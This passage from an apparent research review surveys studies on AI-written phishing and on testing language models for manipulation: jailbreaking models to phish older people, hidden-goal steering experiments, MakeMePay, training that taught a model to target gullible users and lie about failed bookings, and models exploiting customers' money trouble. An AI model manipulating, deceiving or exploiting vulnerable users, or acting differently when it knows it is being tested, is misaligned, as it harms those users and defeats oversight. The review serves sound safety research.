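Phishing needs no long relationship with the victim, so a realistic trial is easier to run than for scams that do. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, a model can produce a personalised email 96% faster than a person can. AI-written emails also tend to combine more persuasion principles, such as scarcity, authority and consistency, than emails written by people. The review found that susceptibility to these emails varies between users, so an average click rate could hide large differences.

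*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, some from a large seniors' community in the south of the state and others from a computer club in the north. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails, and each received one to three phishing emails. Every email had its own link, so the researchers could see who clicked. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

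Some of the volunteers clicked, which shows that AI-written emails can get a response from older people in their own inboxes, though clicking doesn't mean they would have lost anything. The trial can't show that AI made the emails more effective, because nobody received a human-written one. Someone who received three emails also had more chances to click than someone who received one. Members of a computer club may be more careful online than other people their age, and people who agree to a study on emails might be unusually alert or unusually willing to open whatever arrives.

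Tailored emails are harder to test. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied AI-written emails that use details from a person's public social media posts. The researchers decided that sending these emails to their targets would raise serious ethical problems, so they asked other people to judge the emails. One group saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real phishing emails from an industry database. Both groups also saw two harmless emails, and participants didn't know where any of the emails came from.

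Unlike the trial with older volunteers, this design compares AI-written emails with human-written ones, but it measures opinions instead of behaviour. A participant judging an email on a stranger's behalf is already looking for signs of fraud, and the personal details in it mean nothing to them. The intended recipient might find those details reassuring, or might be too busy to notice anything wrong. In the University of Florida study, too, people's judgements of emails in a laboratory poorly predicted what they did at home.

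## How are language models tested for manipulation, and on whom?

Developers and researchers test language models for manipulation in three main ways. They ask a model to persuade someone of something harmful and record whether it tries, they count the manipulative tactics in its messages, or they measure whether it changes what people believe or do. The first two tests measure propensity and need only a simulated user. The third measures efficacy and needs real people, who in the main experiments so far have been paid online volunteers.

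### Will a model try?

The research organisation FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade evaluation tests whether models are willing to try to persuade users. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. One model has instructions to persuade another of a statement, and the second plays a user with their own opinion. A third model decides whether the messages contain an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements range from facts and harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie, to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.

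Kowal and colleagues chose to count attempts partly because nobody can ethically try to talk real participants into terrorism. They also point out that an argument that fails in a study might still work on vulnerable people the study left out. Those people matter in scams because a mass mailing can make money even if hardly anyone pays.

In the first results, every model argued for harmless statements, and many also argued for harmful ones. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30% of the most harmful cases. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the type of harm, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it further to remove its safeguards.

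Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of the most harmful cases. Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, Gemini's result depended heavily on the set-up, so an attempt rate is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used. The rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one calling the task a research study and the other telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. It was about 90% when the model did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot.

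The category closest to a scam is "undermining control". One of its statements is that the user should give the model root access (full control of a computer system), which is much like what tech support scammers ask for. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time in this category and on conspiracy theories, so their near-perfect record on violent crime is a poor guide to how they would respond to a scammer's instructions.

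### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy with real participants. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the US (3,749 participants), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762). All 10,101 participants were crowd-workers, people who do short online tasks for pay.

Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they split an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, typically one that worked faster and one with fewer side effects. The researchers invented the funds and the supplements.

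Each participant then went into one of three groups at random:

- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent facts.
- **Information cards.** Participants turned over cards that favoured one side and never talked to the model.

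Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions, one with no money at stake, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and one involving a small bonus. In the policy experiments, they could donate some or all of $3 or £3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could keep an extra $1 or £1, or invest it in the strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The paper gives the Indian investment bonus as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another.

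A belief counted as strengthened if the participant moved at least halfway from their starting point to complete agreement with the side they already favoured, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side to the model or the cards and crossed the midpoint.

The table gives odds ratios for the model compared with the cards, so a number above 1 means the outcome was more common after a conversation with the model. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

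| Subject | Steering | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Decision that cost nothing | Decision about the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Explicit | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Policy | Non-explicit | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
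| Finance | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Explicit | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Health | Non-explicit | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model had its largest advantage in finance. Among people who at first preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. Finance was also the only subject in which the model significantly affected what people did with their bonus. After explicit steering, 62% invested it, compared with 52% after the cards.

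Investing the bonus may have been reasonable, though. In the US and UK versions, participants who invested could double their money, keep it or lose half. If these outcomes were equally likely, investing $1 would return about $1.17 on average. More than half of the people who read the cards also invested, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could talk someone into a payment clearly against their interests.

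The contrast between finance and health depends partly on the cards. When the explicitly steered model agreed with a participant's starting preference, it strengthened that preference more often in health (59% of cases) than in finance (49%). But the cards strengthened it in 58% of cases in health and only 17% in finance, so the odds ratio is far higher in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain some of the variation. The health cards contained invented customer reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

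The experiments also had no group that talked to a model that informed them fairly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may be a better way to learn about funds than a set of cards. Some of the model's advantage in finance could therefore come from clear explanations rather than manipulation.

Participants also had to stay in their browser window, so they couldn't look up the invented campaign groups. Someone who receives a suspicious offer at home can usually search online or phone a friend, even if the scammer discourages it.

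### Do more manipulative tactics bring more success?

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards another group, doubt about other sources of information, doubt about the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. The most common were fear, hostility and guilt. In the recorded scam calls that Shadel and Pak analysed, false promises of prizes or profits were the most common, followed by scarcity, so the tactics a model uses when arguing about policy may be a poor guide to those it would use to get someone's money.

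In the policy experiments, manipulative responses were more than three times as common under explicit steering as under non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. For example, 14.7% of participants donated after explicit steering and 14.6% after non-explicit steering. Across policy, finance and health, explicit steering worked significantly better in 3 of 12 such comparisons, one in finance and two in health, and the other nine showed no significant difference.

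People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No individual tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. These are only correlations. The model might turn to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them a little.

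The tactic counts are also uncertain. The labelling model labelled about 95% of clear, expert-classified examples correctly, but on a harder set it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts' agreement with both the model and those raters was poor, though slightly higher with the model. The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore more useful for comparing the two kinds of steering than as exact rates.

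Replacing the participants with simulated users raised the rates to 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users converse differently from real people. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the result. Either way, a developer who measures propensity on simulated users can't assume the same rate applies to real conversations.

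### Differences between countries and between people

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of decision the researchers measured, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another.

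That warning is sensible, but these comparisons don't show that the model affected Indians more or less than other people, because they combine participants who talked to the model with participants who read the cards. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of Indians and 10% of Britons donate after reading the cards, and 33% and 13% donate after talking to the model. The combined donation rates would differ greatly between the countries, even though the model adds three percentage points in each. Country would then affect how often people donate without being an effect modifier, measured in percentage points. Comparing each country's odds ratio would be a better test, although the policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries.

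Akbulut and colleagues collected data on participants' personal traits but report no analysis of whether any of these traits changed the effect of the model. After the task, participants answered questions about their knowledge of AI and their attitudes to it. Those in the finance experiments also took a short financial literacy test and answered questions about their willingness to take financial risks. Those in the health experiments said how much they thought about their health.

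Financial literacy and risk-taking would be good factors to study first, since both appear in the research on scam victims and the finance experiments had 3,309 participants. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data, so other researchers may be able to do this. The timing of the questions is a complication, because participants may describe themselves as more willing to take risks after a model has spent several minutes praising a risky fund than they would have before. The published questions don't cover loneliness, money trouble or earlier experience of fraud.

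Google DeepMind recognises some of these limits. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. King says the company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future studies could cover companionship, romance and personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They studied the model as the manipulator and did not examine its use as a writing tool, which was the main way workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT.

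### Hidden motives in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a second large experiment, PUPPET, which looked at a less obvious kind of influence in 1,035 people from the US and UK. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 42, three-quarters were white, and 72% used AI frequently or daily. By comparison, the known victims of mail scams in DeLiema and colleagues' main analysis were 78 on average.

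Participants chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. In some groups the model had a hidden motive that could harm the user, such as encouraging them to spend money or depend on AI. In others it had one meant to help, such as suggesting cheaper options. Some participants talked to a model with no hidden motive. For some participants, the model could also use their answers to questions about their background, values and personality to tailor its advice. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 exchanges. For the loneliness question, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

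Shen and colleagues then tried four existing automatic methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed. One method rated each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.137 with belief change, so they explained about 2% of the variation. The same method's check for unethical strategies had almost no correlation (−0.02). Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict belief change directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but they consistently underestimated how much people's beliefs changed.

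The comparison may slightly understate how well the detectors recognise manipulation. Shen and colleagues measured the size of the change in either direction, so a participant who became suspicious and moved away from the model's goal counted the same as one who moved towards it. But the result fits the weak link between tactics and success in the Google DeepMind experiments. It also fits an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Shen and colleagues cite, in which models with a hidden goal steered people towards harmful choices almost as well without explicit psychological strategies as with them.

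A low score on an automated detector therefore doesn't prove that a model has little influence on people. Detectors are still useful for finding manipulative messages, which a developer may want to prevent even if the messages don't influence anyone.

### When the model asks for money

The test that most resembles a scam is MakeMePay, which OpenAI introduced to evaluate manipulation. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it on people in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. In their version, a model based on GPT-4o tries to get money by any means, without naming a particular cause. Other participants talked to a model that asked for a charity donation or one that recommended a hotel. The study had 274 American participants from Prolific, roughly 90 for each scenario.

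People's odds of giving money to the MakeMePay model were 85% lower than their odds of giving to the charity. Those who had received no special training and did pay gave about $61 on average. Participants earned $12 an hour, so these sums look more like what they said they would pay than money they expected to lose.

Fan and colleagues mainly tested whether education about AI makes people harder to persuade. Before the conversation, about half of the participants completed a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% across the three scenarios. The result is only just significant (P = .045), and the true reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 65%.

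Education and trust in AI did not significantly predict who gave in. But everyone in the study encountered a persuasive model, so the results can't show whether these traits changed the model's effect. A survey in which every respondent had encountered a scammer would have the same limitation.

Each of these experiments with people relied on a single conversation, whereas a romance scammer has weeks to manipulate a victim. Even the texting experiment by Gressel and colleagues lasted only seven days.

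### What companies and the law require

Google DeepMind introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company would then have to assess the risk and show that its safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly.

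Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The definition is about large-scale harm and does not mention particular groups of people. A model that had little effect on most users but could take the savings of a few isolated ones might be hard to classify, depending on how many there were and how much they lost.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracked, and left the subject to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. It still includes fraud in its safety testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests to commit fraud when it works as an agent, taking actions rather than only chatting. This result concerns whether the model helps a fraudster, not how many people its messages would deceive.

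European law pays more attention to who is harmed. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI practices that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if a practice causes significant harm or is likely to. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the assessment of severe risks, including harmful manipulation, which it also defines mainly by its outcomes.

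The research on scam victims only partly supports Article 5's list. Dementia and a lack of savings were both linked to a higher risk in some scams, but age alone predicts much less. The list does not mention loneliness, but a court might treat it as part of someone's social situation.

Testing a model against this law is difficult because of the requirement of significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm to participants, so they have to measure something milder and infer the rest. Akbulut and colleagues say this is the main reason their experiments used minor outcomes. Article 5 does not prescribe an experiment for testing the harmful practices it bans. None of the human studies above set out to recruit people because of a disability, poverty or old age.

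### What the system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card or safety report with a new model, describing how they tested it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes manipulation among its four main areas of risk. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was more effective.

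Kowal and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. The estimated odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they think the most likely explanation is that the newer model was more persuasive. The estimates point that way, but they were too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant. An experiment too small to compare two models across all its participants would be even less able to compare their effects on a vulnerable minority.

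Anthropic's recent tests concern organised influence campaigns more than private conversations. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the company first used this kind of test for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gets tools for running accounts on a simulated social media platform, where moderators and opponents try to stop it. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less safety training to measure the model's capabilities rather than its refusals.

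In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model remained well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself. Claude Mythos 5.1, however, scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified this result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to measure further improvement) and the model's targets were simulated.

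That caution is reasonable, because a model can become very good at influencing simulated people without becoming equally good at influencing real ones, or the reverse. But an inconclusive result shouldn't reassure anyone. A harder simulation would fix the saturation, but Anthropic would need human participants to find out whether the ability carries over to real people.

The newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card also has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

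Tests of propensity have a further weakness if a model can tell that it is being tested. In a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, and advises readers to consider its findings about models' awareness of evaluations. The warning is about alignment tests in general, but it applies equally when a model avoids manipulative tactics with a simulated user.

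The table shows who took part in each test and what the researchers recorded about them.

| Test | Who talked to the model or was its target | What the test measured | Personal traits and their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to Persuade (Kowal and colleagues) | Simulated users only | Willingness to persuade | None from real people |
| Google DeepMind experiments (Akbulut and colleagues) | Crowd-workers in the US, UK and India; 10,101 people including those who only read cards | Tactics, beliefs, small decisions about money | AI literacy and attitudes; financial literacy and risk-taking in finance; health consciousness in health. No reported analysis as effect modifiers |
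| PUPPET (Shen and colleagues) | 1,035 Prolific participants in the US and UK, average age 42 | Beliefs | Background, values and personality, used to tailor the model's advice |
| MakeMePay, charity and hotel scenarios (Fan and colleagues) | 274 Prolific participants in the US | Payments and hotel choices | Education, trust in AI and experience with AI, used as control variables |
| Influence campaigns, Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Simulated targets only | Ability to run a campaign | None from real people |

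## How far does scam evidence apply to AI manipulation?

The manipulation tests described above recorded little about participants' loneliness, money trouble or earlier experience of fraud. That gap matters only if the people who lose money to scammers are also the people a language model could manipulate. Researchers could test this by measuring both kinds of susceptibility in the same people, but none of those experiments appears to have done so. Until someone does, the best available evidence comes from comparing how scams and AI manipulation work.

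### The case for

Scams show that manipulation can succeed against people who have good reason to resist it. A victim might send $2,000 to a stranger, and many mail scam victims paid more than once. Persuasion experiments rarely measure decisions with such large losses. For example, a participant loses nothing by changing their mind about facial recognition.

Some risk factors also depend little on whether the person is dealing with a human or an AI. A person with no savings is short of money whether the offer comes from a caller or a chatbot, and dementia presumably impairs judgement in both cases. The tactics overlap too. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, and impostor scams rely on both.

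Scam evidence applies almost directly to AI-run fraud, because workers in scam compounds already used ChatGPT every day and the people they targeted were ordinary scam victims.

### The case against

A scammer is usually a stranger who makes contact first, so suspicion is the target's first defence. People open an assistant themselves, often because it has helped them before. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, show how much influence an assistant can give a company. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search engine moved those titles up the results, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias.

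A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%, not a significant change. Knowing about the scam is the best-supported protection in scam research, so this result suggests that the protection may not extend to AI manipulation. But the stakes were low, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and a reader may not care who is promoting a novel that appeals to them. The experiment doesn't show that a warning would fail if someone's savings were at risk.

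People who distrust strangers may still trust software. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either a neutral AI adviser or one with a hidden aim, for imaginary purchases and personal problems. With personal problems, 42.3% of those who talked to the basic manipulative adviser switched to a harmful option, compared with 12.8% of those with the neutral one. The gap was also large for purchases, though the paper's abstract and results give different figures. Most people still rated the manipulative adviser as helpful.

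In the purchase scenarios, people who trusted AI more tended to make more harmful choices, but the link was not statistically significant (P = .09). If the link is real, a chatbot could still easily mislead a person who hangs up on every unknown caller, and a questionnaire based on scam research would not identify that person as vulnerable.

AI manipulation can also cause a different kind of harm from scams. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research on companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. When users said goodbye, many of the apps replied with emotionally manipulative messages, and some users' activity after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. These users have not sent money to a criminal, and they may be glad to return the next day. Scam researchers count payments, which does little to show when attachment to a chatbot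 has become harmful.

These objections apply most to risk factors that involve strangers. Answering unknown calls exposes people to phone scammers but probably has little to do with how they use an assistant. Loneliness and money trouble are more likely to carry over, because they give people reasons to seek companionship or financial advice from an AI.

### Does it help to know a person's weak points?

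Scam workers ask about a target's job, family and savings because they expect the answers to be useful. Experiments with language models have had mixed results on how much such knowledge helps.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that tailored messages were more persuasive in a series of studies with 1,788 people. In one study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, such as one for extraverts and one for quiet, reserved people. The more extraverted a participant was, the more they preferred the extravert's version. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the preferences were weaker but did not disappear when participants knew that an AI had tailored the advertisements.

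Someone can prefer one advertisement to another without going on to buy a phone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, used a stricter measure. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They also trained models on personal data that included age, gender and party.

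The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, about five times as much as personalisation.

Other results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that tailored appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse in both. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say they never took this to mean that personalisation doesn't work, and that later models or methods might do better.

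Experiments on political persuasion are a poor test of whether a model can exploit need or loneliness. The models in the 2025 experiments had data on people's political views, but not on who was in debt or recently widowed. They also had to argue for a fixed position, so personal data could change only how they argued. A scammer can also change the offer, promising work to someone who has lost a job, or affection to someone who lives alone.

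Another limitation is that models without personal data still talked to the participant and could adapt to whatever the person told them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having the data beforehand, which may be less than the full value of knowing the person. These experiments didn't test whether exploiting need works, and their limitations aren't evidence that it does.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing evidence. They tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They asked each model repeatedly which option it would recommend, and kept the cases where its answers clearly favored one option. Then they gave the model an instruction, hidden from the customer, to sell the other option. In one example, a customer who said money was very tight asked whether to take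 a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The model always recommended the refund without the instruction, but when instructed to sell the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with customers who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models (those anyone can download and run), the instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Having nobody to ask made no overall difference, but when a model did exploit it, its most common tactic was to present itself as someone the customer could rely on.

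The customers were invented, so this study shows that models will exploit a person's weak points, but not whether this works. It is still closer to a scam than the political experiments are, because the models exploited anxiety and lack of money.

### Can harm fall on a few users?

A model that manipulated only the people most likely to give in could look harmless in average results. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training could produce such a model.

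The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. Some conversations resembled therapy, with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of responsible advice, but a few "gameable" ones approved when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

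Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently was the only way to get good ratings from both. The model learned to do this even without being told outright that these users were gullible.

Standard tests could easily miss this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Testing on real people might not help much either, because a random sample of 100 users would include two gameable ones on average, and none about 13% of the time.

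The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. But in a booking task where the model had originally lied about failed bookings, it learned after this filtering to talk people out of booking instead.

All the users were simulated, and the 2% was an assumption, not an estimate of how many real people are this susceptible. The background notes also made the gameable users easy to recognise. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target susceptible users if they exist and the model can recognise them, but not how often that happens in real products.

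Scam losses are also concentrated among a few victims, but some of them had more money to lose, so this is weak evidence that a small group is unusually easy to persuade.

Later work has found selective behaviour without this kind of experimental training. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a sales goal in their instructions, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to pursue it. However, the goal came from the business, so the study doesn't show that feedback from real users teaches models to target anyone.

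The exceptions are encouraging because they suggest that developers can build models that don't target people in this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it far more often, but the sales instruction made it less likely to exploit money trouble than to exploit a customer's statement that money was no issue.

Detecting the behaviour is harder. General-purpose models averaged at most 62% accuracy at distinguishing exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% when given only the reply.

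### Are large effects plausible?

Sceptics argue that one-off attempts at persuasion usually have little effect, whoever makes them. Coppock and colleagues' 2020 analysis of 59 experiments on political advertising found that an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Many scammers ask for something small before asking for something larger, but in a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues, nearly half the studies of this technique found no effect or the opposite of the expected one.

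The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues fit this view, since finance was the only area where the model significantly changed what people did with their bonus. The sceptics conclude that AI's main advantage in short conversations is its speed and scale. They are more worried about AI companions that people talk to for months, and want more research on how dependence develops and what helps people break it.

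The best reply is in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

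These are large effects, but signing a petition takes little effort. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus, and the conversation raised the average donation by only 8p. The effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which fits the sceptics' view that people are hard to talk into something they oppose.

That is less reassuring for scams. People who reply to a fake job advertisement already want a job, and many targets of romance scams already want a relationship, so the scammer only has to use that wish to get them to pay.

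The petition experiments also weaken the earlier evidence against personalisation. A method's effect on opinions barely correlated with its effect on signatures (r = 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a technique that adds 0.43 points to a change of opinion could have a larger or smaller effect on what people do.

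The two sides disagree less about long relationships than they seem to. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay that takes the threat more seriously, also points to the time people may spend with AI companions and assistants. Romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks building trust, supports that concern. But trust doesn't automatically lead to payment. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

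### Which AI risks does scam research inform?

| AI risk | Relevance | What carries over | What may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud run or assisted by AI | Direct | Steps from contact to loss, scammers' tactics, most vulnerability factors | Who gets targeted, if AI makes it cheap to pursue everyone |
| Companions, financial advice and sales assistants | Partial | Money trouble, financial literacy, perhaps loneliness | Exposure to strangers, the value of warnings, harm measured by payment |
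| Political persuasion | Weak | Some tactics, such as appeals to fear | Most vulnerability factors and every measure of loss |

Scam evidence applies directly when a criminal uses a model against somebody else, because the victim is in much the same position as in a scam without AI. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) presents a test for this situation, covering abuses including romance scams. In some of its 110 prompts, a user asks an AI agent to help manipulate someone, for instance by making an urgent request for money seem emotionally reasonable. Other prompts come from people who suspect that they are being manipulated, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss the subject. The test measures whether a model will help with manipulation, so scam research is a better guide to who would be hurt if it did.

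Of the partial cases, financial advice is probably the closest to scams, because the harm is still lost money and low financial literacy is a fairly consistent risk factor for scams. For companion chatbots, the most relevant factor is loneliness, but the scam evidence on loneliness is contradictory, and nobody knows whether lonely people who pay scammers resemble those who become dependent on a chatbot.

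Political persuasion has the least in common with fraud. Researchers have no payment to count, and people disagree about which changes of opinion are harmful. Political persuasion also seems to work differently. In the 2025 experiments, models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and in the most persuasive set-ups almost 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Knowing about the issue may give voters some protection against this, but their savings or lottery habits are probably of very little use in predicting who will be persuaded.

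## Can a language model play the victim?

Many researchers avoid harming participants by having a second language model play the victim. This also lets them repeat the same conversation thousands of times at very little cost.

Experiments with people are harder to run. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of software that warns people during scam calls, couldn't ethically reproduce a real scam. It told participants beforehand that the call might be a scam, so they were highly suspicious from the start. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a paper on simulated phishing, says that human experiments are slow and expensive and can cover only a limited range of attacks.

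But a simulated victim can measure susceptibility only if it gives in when a real person would, and most of the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

### Building a simulated victim

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, SE-VSim. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access.

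SE-VSim gives the model a short written description of the victim, based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Each victim is high or low in one trait, which makes ten types. A highly agreeable victim, for example, is described as "always willing to help others". The model is prompted to play this person and write only the victim's side of the conversation.

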